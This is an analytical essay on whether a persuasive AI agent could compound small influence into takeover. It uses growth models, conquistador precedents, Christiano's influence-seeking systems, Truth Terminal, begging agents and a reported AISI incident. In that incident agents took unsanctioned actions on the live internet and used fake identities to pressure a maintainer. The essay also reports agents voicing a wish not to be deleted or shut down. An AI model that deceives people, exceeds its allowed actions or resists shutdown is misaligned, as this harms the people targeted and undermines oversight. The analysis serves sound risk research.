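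There is little evidence so far that AI changes minds on a large scale in ordinary life. AI companies that investigated influence campaigns run with their models found little sign that people shared the output widely, and only around 1 per cent of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they don't cover private conversations, and fraud victims are often too embarrassed to report what happened. There are also signs that AI influences decisions that cost somebody money. By one estimate, complaints written by AI are 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people.

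A chatbot that raises someone's support for the monarchy from 40 to 53 can't necessarily get that person to follow its instructions, and these experiments don't show that people will do so against their own interests. Fraudsters get people to comply by pretending to be someone the victim already obeys or trusts. Executives have authorised transfers of millions after such deceptions, and criminals also use AI imitations of people to get login details from technical staff. An agent trying to get money or access might do better by impersonating someone than by making 37 checkable claims.

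Averages may also be the wrong measure. A political campaign has to persuade many people, so it matters that most never reply, but the small persuader needs only a few who are unusually willing to help. If one in a thousand of Vector's 35,000 conversations had ended with somebody handing over a password, that would have been 35 passwords. An average effect on opinion can't show how common such people are, and an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment to find out.

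## Whether a little influence can grow into a lot

A few unusually willing people would matter much more to the small persuader if they helped it find others, because its influence would then compound. Supporters could recommend it to their friends, and their subscriptions could pay for advertisements that bring in more supporters. An employee's login to a shop's mailing list might let it reach a hundred thousand people who have never heard of it.

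Software also has an advantage over human recruiters because it can copy itself. A charity that wants a second good fundraiser has to hire and train one, but the program can rent another computer and run a copy with the same skills and the same notes on every reader. If an average subscriber pays $10 in total, and winning a new one costs $5 in computing and advertisements, each subscriber pays for two more.

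### From ten supporters to a million

Suppose that every month each supporter exposes 100 new people to the program, 0.5 per cent of those people join, and 10 per cent of existing supporters leave. For every 100 supporters, 50 people join and 10 leave, so the total grows by 40 per cent a month. After n months, ten supporters become 10 × 1.4ⁿ, which reaches a million when n = ln(100,000)/ln(1.4), or about 34 months.

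For most of that time, the program looks unimportant. It has 567 supporters after a year and about 32,000 after two years, but it gains the last half million in about two months.

| Change to the assumptions | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|
| None | 34 months |
| 5 per cent of people join | 6.5 months |
| 0.25 per cent join | 82 months |
| 0.1 per cent join | Never |
| Only 5 per cent of supporters leave each month | 31 months |
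| The program starts with 100 supporters | 27 months |

The result depends mostly on how many people each supporter recruits. A supporter with a 10 per cent chance of leaving each month stays for ten months on average, and at the original join rate recruits five people in that time. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases, which spread if each case causes more than one new case and die out if each causes fewer than one. At a join rate of 0.1 per cent, each supporter recruits one replacement, and the number of supporters stays at ten.

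There is no particular reason to believe the 0.5 per cent figure. Vector's campaign agents got about 1.2 conversations per hundred texts, so to reach 0.5 per cent, about 43 per cent of those conversations would have had to produce a supporter. A friend's recommendation probably works better than a text from a stranger, but few people meet 100 new people a month.

### Saturation, rivals and removal

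The model also assumes an unlimited supply of new people. Suppose only 50,000 people could ever be interested. As more of them join, each supporter reaches fewer people who haven't. With S supporters, each recruits 0.5 × (1 − S/50,000) people a month. Growth stops when this rate falls to 0.1, at 40,000 supporters. The program would have about 20,000 supporters after two years and just under 40,000 after 34 months, instead of a million.

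Growth could also stop with billions of people left to recruit if the easily persuaded join first and the join rate for everyone else is below 0.1 per cent.

Rivals have a similar effect. If two equally good programs split the people who would have joined one, each gets 0.25 per cent and takes nearly seven years to reach a million. With five programs, none grows. Rivals also bid up the price of advertisements. Once it costs $10 to win a subscriber who pays $10, subscriptions pay only for replacements.

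A platform could stop the program's growth without removing it completely. Cutting it off from 29 per cent of its supporters every month would cancel growth of 40 per cent a month. If 5 per cent of people joined, though, the platform would have to cut off about 83 per cent every month.

Removal might instead be all or nothing. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody shuts the program down, it has a 2.8 per cent chance of lasting 34 months, compared with 48 per cent for lasting seven. If somebody started 100 copies, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one lasted 34 months, assuming their fates were independent. They wouldn't be, because a platform that found one copy could search for the others, and the copies would compete for the same people.

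### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups have sometimes gained control over very large ones. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three cases from the early 1500s and argues that they make it more plausible that an AI with few resources could take over the world.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. He fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The people of the capital drove him out in 1520, but he returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won.

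About 99 per cent of that army was local. Its growth from 500 men works out at 23 to 27 per cent a month, compared with 40 per cent in the toy model, though Cortés gained whole cities at a time rather than individual recruits.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor at a meeting and ruled through puppets. In 1506 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped plan the seizure of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. He had largely carried out the plan by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

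Better technology helped all three men, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, the warriors probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience with unfamiliar peoples. He adds that he isn't a historian.

Kokotajlo explains the mechanism more clearly in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He describes a takeover as largely a matter of convincing people to obey you. An invader doesn't have to defeat everybody at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

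One commenter on the talk proposed modelling conquest like an epidemic. Once an advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on how big the advantage is. The richest people own businesses that could grow to the size of the world economy, though they aren't a million times cleverer than everyone else. The toy model behaves the same way. With a join rate of 0.5 per cent, the program ends up with 80 per cent of the people who could ever be interested, and a rate ten times higher raises this only to 98 per cent.

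### Local allies and smallpox

Historians give the local people a much larger role. Another commenter, citing Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that Mexico contained many peoples who were looking for allies against one another. On this view, the Tlaxcalans, who had their own quarrel with the Aztecs, used Cortés as much as he used them. The Spanish also left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through existing systems. Direct control took far longer, and the last indigenous rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933.

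This weakens the precedent, because an army of 100,000 allies with their own aims isn't the same as 100,000 obedient followers. But the precedent is still relevant, since the Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and came to dominate them too. An AI might likewise gain help quickly from people who wanted to use it against their rivals.

Disease is the other common objection. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in Mexico, and by one account it had wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command by the time Cortés returned. Kokotajlo replies that it arrived after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and been driven out, that it also killed his allies, and that he still had to fight his way in against a large army. Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Afonso had neither advantage, but he captured ports, which is a smaller achievement than conquering an empire.

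Kokotajlo anticipates the complaint that he picked convenient cases. He predicted from the first two that a similar third would exist, then searched and found Afonso. Asked about failures, he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too. Even so, conquering two empires and taking control of an ocean's trade is a lot of success for so few attempts.

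These cases show that small groups can sometimes gain control quickly, at least where the people they meet are already divided. They are weaker evidence about a program that only writes messages, because the conquistadors had swords and hostages, and may have got their first meetings by claiming to represent a powerful king. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a human faction that has AI advisers and defeats its human rivals. By the end of the conflict, the advisers have become the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't.

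### Culture overhang

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a new method can exploit at once. The usual example is computing power, but some people also talk about a "culture overhang", the many tools and institutions in the modern world that a capable newcomer could use. A brilliant machine in the Stone Age couldn't have done much, even if everyone it met obeyed it, because they had only stone tools and their own labour to offer. In 1995 it would have found banks and telephones, but not many people online. Today, a program can rent computers, move money, hire a stranger for an afternoon and talk to millions of people.

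This is a good reason to expect an influential agent to grow faster now than it would have thirty years ago. In the toy model, it means each supporter can reach more people and has more to hand over.

The tools that society provides are a better reason to expect the agent to gain power than to expect it to outgrow everyone else, since companies, fraudsters and the police have the same tools. A genius today has far more power than a genius in the Stone Age, but not much more than her neighbours, because most of what she can do comes from a society that they can use too. Many of the tools also depend on permission. Banks check who their customers are, employers decide who gets a login, and a program with no legal standing has to act in somebody else's name.

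### Patterns that seek influence

Christiano makes a more general argument for compounding that doesn't require an agent to set out to gain power. In *What failure looks like*, he points out that organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth all tend to expand their own influence. Anything that does so can come to dominate a large system unless it faces competition or somebody suppresses it.

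Given time, a small advantage in growth rate is enough to turn a little influence into a lot. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI systems in an economy use some of their income to make more copies of themselves. Their number grows by 5 per cent a month, while the number of other systems grows by 2 per cent. After about 13 years, the expanding systems would make up half of the total. If people found and deleted an extra 3 per cent of the expanding systems every month, their share wouldn't rise.

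Christiano thinks training could produce influence-seeking systems by accident. Developers keep the versions of a model that perform well, and a version that sought influence would perform well in order to get it. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, and only one of them is the goal its developers intended. However, developers reach a capable model through small changes to less capable ones, so they might get a system that does roughly what they want before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to succeed. Christiano doesn't know how often influence-seeking would appear, but he finds it very plausible that it would appear by default.

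If people respond by giving more influence only to systems that seem honest and helpful, then seeming so becomes the best way to gain influence. He compares suppression to an immune system and thinks it works only while the people or programs doing it understand more than the systems they are trying to catch.

This argument supports the compounding premise, but it describes a very different path from the small persuader's. Christiano expects AI systems to spend a long time gaining influence by being useful. The sudden failure would come at the end, when society depends on so many of them that it can't recover if they fail together. He thinks failure probably won't look like a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. He also worries that if people keep fixing the small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

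### Truth Terminal

The best-known AI agent to gain both followers and money is Truth Terminal, an account on X. The researcher Andy Ayrey made it by training an openly available language model from Meta on his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Truth Terminal became a millionaire on 20 October 2024, according to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024).

The money came in two stages. First, the account told the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen what it wanted. IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* lists the requests as a computer processor for the account, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in Bitcoin.

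A few months later, somebody created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, based on a joke religion that Truth Terminal kept posting about. Another user asked for Truth Terminal's wallet address so that people could send it some of the coins. It replied, and it also endorsed the coin. The coins' total value passed $500 million in little more than a week, according to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024). Truth Terminal held about 1.93 million coins, which were worth a million dollars once the price reached 52 cents.

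| Step | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Wrote the posts | Ayrey chose among its outputs and approved the posts |
| The $50,000 | Asked for money and named the amounts | Andreessen agreed and paid |
| The coin | Endorsed it and gave a wallet address | An anonymous user created it and traders bought it |
| Looking after the money | Had no direct control | Ayrey acted for it, and later a foundation held its wallets |

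Ayrey played a large part in this. Blockworks reports that the account had 113,000 followers, but calls it only half true that the coin came from an AI agent, because Ayrey approved the posts. He also decided which messages the account answered. Many people tried to trick Truth Terminal into sending them money, but Lazar considers this pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey himself held 1.25 million of the coins.

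The AI did have some influence over Ayrey, though. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he says that its humour persuaded him to act on its behalf, and that early on it told him it didn't want to be deleted. He later set up a foundation to hold its wallets and protect it from interference. In a post quoted by Coinlive, he describes this as temporary guardianship, intended to make Truth Terminal independent. This is serious evidence that an AI could win over its own operator, although he was already an enthusiast and was making money from it.

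The case partly shows influence compounding, since the posts brought followers, the followers helped bring a coin, and the coin brought publicity. But this happened through a few large strokes of luck, not steady growth of 40 per cent a month. Shortly before, another AI account, Fi, had a coin in its honour that didn't take off. Blockworks notes that there are millions of such coins, nearly all of them half-baked. Looking only at the one that succeeded would make the process seem much more reliable than it is.

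Truth Terminal also captured very little of the coin's value. When the price reached 85 cents in late October 2024, the account's holding was worth about $1.6 million, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the coin's total value of almost $900 million. The price had earlier plunged when somebody took a spelling mistake as a sign that a human was writing the posts. So the audience valued the account largely because it was an AI, and a persuader that hid being an AI couldn't gain influence in this way.

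### Agents that ask for money and help

The AI Village is a more modest example. Sage, a non-profit, runs it as a public experiment in which language-model agents have their own computers and a shared chat. In 2025 Sage asked four agents to raise money for a charity of their choice, and they collected about $2,000 in roughly a month. Later it asked the agents to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They planned an event in a San Francisco park, and about two dozen people came.

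The agents did much of the writing and planning. But Sage chose the goals and paid for the computers, members of the public could offer advice in the chat, and a human volunteer helped run the event. The donations went to charity, so the agents couldn't spend them on reaching more people. In 2025, agents could evidently organise small projects with human help, of the kind a keen teenager might manage.

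*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that beg people for $20 and say they'll be shut down without it, sometimes pretending to be children. This could sustain an agent even if very few people paid. If sending a message cost a tenth of a cent, the agent would break even when one person in 20,000 paid. It would grow only if it could keep spending the extra income on messages to new people who were equally generous, and people presumably become less generous as they receive more of these messages.

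### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

A more serious case happened by accident in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

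In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The researchers had set the task, allowed internet access and switched off the model companies' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, and they behaved this way even in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that the people were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 independent signs of a general tendency.

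Unlike Truth Terminal, this agent chose for itself whom to influence and what to ask for. It wanted access in order to finish a task, as the small persuader might, and it approached someone who could grant it. There was also a little compounding, since one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

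AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it depended on people being careful rather than on a technical barrier. An agent that could copy itself might approach 100 maintainers instead of one. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one gave in would be 87 per cent. In practice, the first few to refuse could warn the rest, so the agent would do better to ask them all at once.

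## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

People would get little warning if AI agents suddenly became much better at persuasion, so it matters how often technologies have improved suddenly in the past. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, spent several years collecting cases and published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

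### Measuring a jump in years

For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and worked out how fast it had been rising. They then calculated how many years it would have taken to reach each new record at the old rate, and subtracted the years that had actually passed since the previous record. Suppose a record rose by 2 units a year until it reached 600, stayed there for five years, and then a new machine reached 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years.

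Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage instead. If the growth rate is g, a rise from A to B after t years is a jump of ln(B/A)/g − t years. For example, at 2 per cent growth a year, a machine that doubles the record after five years is about 30 years early.

AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Even a large jump may not be very surprising if the earlier records were few or erratic, because the trend could have continued in many ways. One of the researchers therefore judged which jumps clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls these "robust".

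AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a sudden change that it wouldn't count as a discontinuity. If nothing improves for a century and then a hundred years of expected progress arrives in one day, the size of the jump is zero because the technology has only caught up with its expected level, even though anyone who was there would find the change sudden.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

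The researchers examined 38 trends. Twelve of them, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
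| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
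| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large, robust jumps made up about 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend. On average, each trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump per year, or about one every thousand years. If AI were typical of these trends, its chance of such a jump in a given decade would be about 1 per cent.

That figure is rough. Pooling every year of every trend gives a rate of only 0.02 per cent, because some trends include thousands of years with hardly any records. But most of the jumps came after 1800, so the modern rate may be higher than the average, although modern records are also better.

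The researchers also deliberately looked for jumps, so their 32 per cent is roughly an upper limit for technologies in general. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching for steep-looking graphs. They offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship. AI Impacts compared it with the Royal Navy's largest ships. If one assumes those ships would have kept growing at a constant percentage rate, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But their growth rate had been rising, and the curve that fits their sizes would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. By that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.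 Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, still expects the overall picture to hold, and would be surprised if more checking added or removed more than three of the ten events.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* starts with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to try to avoid the selection problem. Its author read briefly about each and judged that 12 (24 per cent) had seen a big jump. If a stricter check confirmed a third of these, as the author assumes, 4 of the 50 (8 per cent) would have had a large, robust jump. The author rounds this to 10 per cent and estimates that a technology that does jump has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. Multiplying the two gives each technology a 0.1 per cent chance of a jump per year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

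The match isn't strong confirmation, because the one-third was a guess. A commenter from AI Impacts pointed out that the list mixes broad categories such as robotics with narrow ones such as condoms, and a broad category has more chances to contain a jump. For AI, the author raises the estimates to 30 per cent and 2 per cent a year, which multiply to 0.6 per cent, but admits to having no principled method for this.

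### How three of the jumps happened

Before 1945, people took about a thousand years to improve explosives from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That jump was just over 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the figure at about 7,000 years.

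The main reason was new physics. Nuclear weapons split the nucleus of the atom, which holds vastly more energy than the bonds between atoms that chemical explosives rearrange. A nuclear explosion also needs a critical mass of material. Suppose each atom that splits causes k others to split on average. If k is below 1, a single split leads to 1/(1 − k) splits in total, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If k is above 1, the reaction can grow until the material runs low or blows apart. Adding a little more uranium can therefore turn an almost inert pile into a very active one.

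People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have the critical mass threshold in mind. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this threshold is separate from the jump in explosive power. Critical mass helps explain why nobody could start with a tiny atomic bomb, but not why nuclear fuel holds millions of times as much energy per kilogram as chemical explosives.

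Heavy spending also mattered in the case of nuclear weapons. Physicists mostly came to think the weapons were plausible from about 1939, and over the next few years the United States spent about $23 billion on them in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* puts this at roughly 1 per cent of the country's 1943 GDP and suggests that the prospect of a jump may have attracted the money. Spending a small amount every year made little sense if only a huge project could produce a bomb.

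Nuclear weapons weren't obviously more cost-effective than conventional explosives at first. In 2014 dollars, building one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. Including development, the early bombs cost $111,000 per ton. So one measure of explosives jumped by thousands of years of progress, while cost-effectiveness may not have improved at all. A reader commenting on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that the cost comparison misses the point, because what changed the world was that physics allowed such a weapon at all. The reader is right about the consequences, since a country that could destroy a city with one aircraft had a new kind of power even if it had overpaid for it.

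Transatlantic flight brought a jump in speed without requiring new physics. Steamships had cut the crossing from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours. Their modified bomber averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

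Planes had become fast gradually, though. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could barely fly a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, and once one had enough range to cross, all those gains in speed showed up in the record at once.

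The missile of 1957 crossed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands a distance R away has a horizontal speed of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this is about 7,000 knots, so any missile that could cross the Atlantic had to be much faster than any plane. Grace thinks somebody watching rockets improve could have predicted the jump.

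Superconductors are materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Until 1986, researchers raised the record for that temperature by an average of 0.41 degrees a year, and the leading theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 they found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one that worked at 93. That gain of 58 degrees would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, so it counts as a jump of about 140 years.

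More discoveries followed quickly, and the record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that the average rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times the earlier rate. This average starts in 1986, so it includes the jump. From 1988 to 1993 the record rose only to a little above 130 kelvin, which is closer to 1 degree a year. That was still more than twice the old rate, but most of the gain came in two years, as researchers worked through a class of materials that hardly anyone had tried before.

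### What a self-learning agent would resemble

The undiscovered learning method that Byrnes expects would be most like nuclear weapons, since it would depend on a principle that almost nobody had used before. But the bomb took an enormous project, so the comparison gives less support to his idea of a small team in a basement. Physicists could also estimate the energy in a nucleus before they built anything, while nobody can calculate how persuasive or intelligent a machine would be if it learned the way a brain does.

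The small persuader is more like the plane. Chatbots can already change opinions more than champion debaters can, but mostly in experiments where people are paid to talk to them. Outside experiments, an agent also has to get strangers to reply, handle money and keep working for months without getting stuck. If developers removed the last of these obstacles, persuasive skill that had been improving for years might suddenly start to affect people outside experiments, so influence could jump even if no underlying skill had.

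But crossing a threshold doesn't always cause a jump. In the earlier example of compounding, each supporter introduces the program to 100 people a month, and a tenth of supporters leave each month. The program needs 0.1 per cent of the people it meets to join to replace the supporters it loses. Suppose its join rate rises slowly from 0.08 to 0.12 per cent. It goes from shrinking by 2 per cent a month to growing by 2 per cent, and then takes 35 months to double. Alcock and Brown's crossing was a jump because planes were already much faster than ships when they gained the range to cross the Atlantic. Similarly, a persuasive program would jump only if it was already very good at everything else when it overcame the last obstacle.

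Superconductors are a better comparison for AI research as a whole. One surprising result shows researchers where to look, and they find several related ones. A new way of training agents might lead to a similar series of successes, and the first would be a warning that others were coming.

### Smooth trends and sudden changes of speed

Many famous inventions did not cause a large jump in the measures the researchers checked. The energy of particle accelerators rose smoothly, as did the capacity of communication lines from 1840 to 2015. Deaths from syphilis in the United States didn't fall abruptly when penicillin arrived. An earlier drug already worked about as well for people who took it, though it was much more unpleasant. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in an image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was very short.

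Chess is the closest of these cases to a self-learning agent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of ten years or more in the rating of the best program on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable jump was four years, in 2008, when a strong new program appeared and the testers moved some programs to faster computers.

AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours during this period, though it never entered the list. Programs built on its approach later did, but they weren't much stronger than the others. Adrien (2024), on the website Techno-Science, reports that one of them, LC0, was 4 points below Stockfish on a list where progress had been linear. So even a method that learns extremely quickly may produce programs only about as strong as existing ones.

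Steady progress can still have abrupt consequences. Chess programs improved steadily for years, but most people noticed only in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can often predict what level a steady trend will reach in a year or two, but that this doesn't tell them which level will matter in the real world.

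Jumps also tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Before 1956, the flight speed record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year. That year a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by an average of 129 miles an hour each year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, people who see one surprising advance in AI should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

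Part of the pattern may come from the method, because a change to a faster steady rate can look like a jump when records are sparse. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then starts rising by 20. If the next record comes five years later, it will be 100 units higher, which is 50 years of progress at the old rate. Since only five years passed, the method counts this as a jump of 45 years. Superconductors don't have this problem, since the record rose by 58 degrees in about a year, but older technologies with sparse records might.

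### Effort and first versions

The Atlantic trends also suggest that progress can be smoother when people are trying to beat a record. Between 1841 and 1909, passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest crossing. AI Impacts found only one jump of ten or more years' progress in that period, and it was exactly ten years. It found five in the century of flight, when fewer people cared about the Atlantic record.

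People who want to beat a record look for every small improvement, which leaves fewer large ones for later. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* suggests that this helps explain the steady rise of scores on ImageNet, the image-labelling test that AlexNet made famous. AI Impacts found a similar pattern among its 38 trends. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, while other trends had 0.7. People value many such features without making them the main goal.

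AI Impacts also gives an economic reason to expect the measures people care about most to rise smoothly, even when there is a threshold. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make one. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would pay much more for a much better gun, so value for money would hardly change. The nuclear costs fit this argument fairly well.

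This makes a large jump in persuasion less likely, as the comparison with Go suggested, but effort doesn't always prevent a jump. In 1919, several teams were competing for a large prize that the *Daily Mail* had offered for a non-stop Atlantic flight. They couldn't produce a series of slightly faster crossings, because a plane with nearly enough range would come down in the sea. A commenter on the ImageNet essay argues that many small gains today don't rule out a large one just before human-level AI.

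People who expect a jump also reply that technologies improve much less smoothly in their first versions than when they are mature. New airliners are usually only a little better than the ones they replace, but early planes went from hops of a few hundred feet to ocean crossings in 16 years. On this view, the chance of a jump depends largely on how mature AI is. If human-level systems turn out to be larger language models, they will come late in the life of a technology that thousands of people are refining, but they may be among the first versions of a new technology if they need a new learning method.

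The first version of a technology can also have a high value on some feature from the start. The first plane was 40 feet wide, for example, and planes did not have to grow to that width from near zero. AI Impacts doubts that this happens with features that matter much, because people will usually have been pursuing the same goal by other means. The first AI to run its own fraud might be entirely new, but criminals already steal money, so it would be a jump only if it stole far more than they did.

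### Ten years of progress in AI

Measuring jumps in years of progress allows comparisons between bridges and superconductors. The measure works badly for AI, because a year of progress is a much larger advance when the field is moving quickly.

| Time for the measure to double | Gain from a six-month jump | Gain from a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years (explosives before 1945) | 0.07 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
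| Two years | 19 per cent | 32-fold |
| Four months | 2.8-fold | About a billionfold |

Before 1945, an explosive 1.4 per cent better than the last would have been ten years ahead of the trend, and hardly anyone would have noticed. If some measure of AI doubles every four months, a ten-year jump is 30 doublings, or an improvement of about 1.07 billion times. An AI that improved a thousandfold overnight would be only about three years and four months ahead of its trend, so AI Impacts wouldn't report it as a discontinuity.

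A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives an example of this without treating it as a weakness. The commenter imagined the United States secretly spending five years on an AI project as large, relative to its economy, as the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. The project would cost about $1 trillion, when the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million. But computing power for the largest training runs was growing so quickly that a ten-thousandfold increase would amount to slightly under four years of progress. The commenter took this as a reason to expect no large discontinuity, though the result would still astonish everyone outside the project.

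Another commenter on the same essay argues that smooth progress on a specialist's graph is almost useless for judging danger, and asks whether ships improved continuously from the Aztecs' point of view. European shipbuilders had centuries to get used to better ships, while the Aztecs had to deal with the results when Cortés landed.

The small persuader might start growing quickly after a jump of only six months' progress, one-twentieth the size of the smallest jump that AI Impacts counts. Suppose competition from rivals has raised the cost of winning a subscriber to $10, the same amount a subscriber pays, so the program can't grow. If a new model then makes its messages 2.8 times as effective for the same money, each new subscriber costs about $3.50, and the income from one pays for nearly three more.

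## Feedback loops and unused computing power as causes of rapid gains

AI might help build the better model that gets a stalled persuader growing again. If AI does some of the research that produces better AI, and the better AI then does that research faster, progress could speed up even with the same number of people and computers. This is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion. The size of the speedup depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next one.

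### Reinvesting intelligence

Yudkowsky calls this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, run faster or improve its own methods, and any of these gives it more intelligence to reinvest. He illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The team shut it down after 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

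The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If it had reached 1.0006 without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same increase would have taken 1.4 seconds. So the speed depends on how long each round takes and how much it returns. Yudkowsky points out that an investment that grows by 0.1 per cent an hour is far better than one that grows 100-fold in a year. With the gains reinvested, the first grows about 6,300-fold in a year. An AI that rewrites its own code might reinvest its gains within hours, but one that needs new chips has to wait for somebody to make them.

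If the return is too low, progress dwindles. This could happen, for example, if each tenfold increase in effort brings only the same small gain as the last. If the return is just high enough, economic growth gradually speeds up as AI takes over more of the world's work, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If the return is high and the rounds are short, one AI might become far more intelligent than people before anyone finishes another chip factory.

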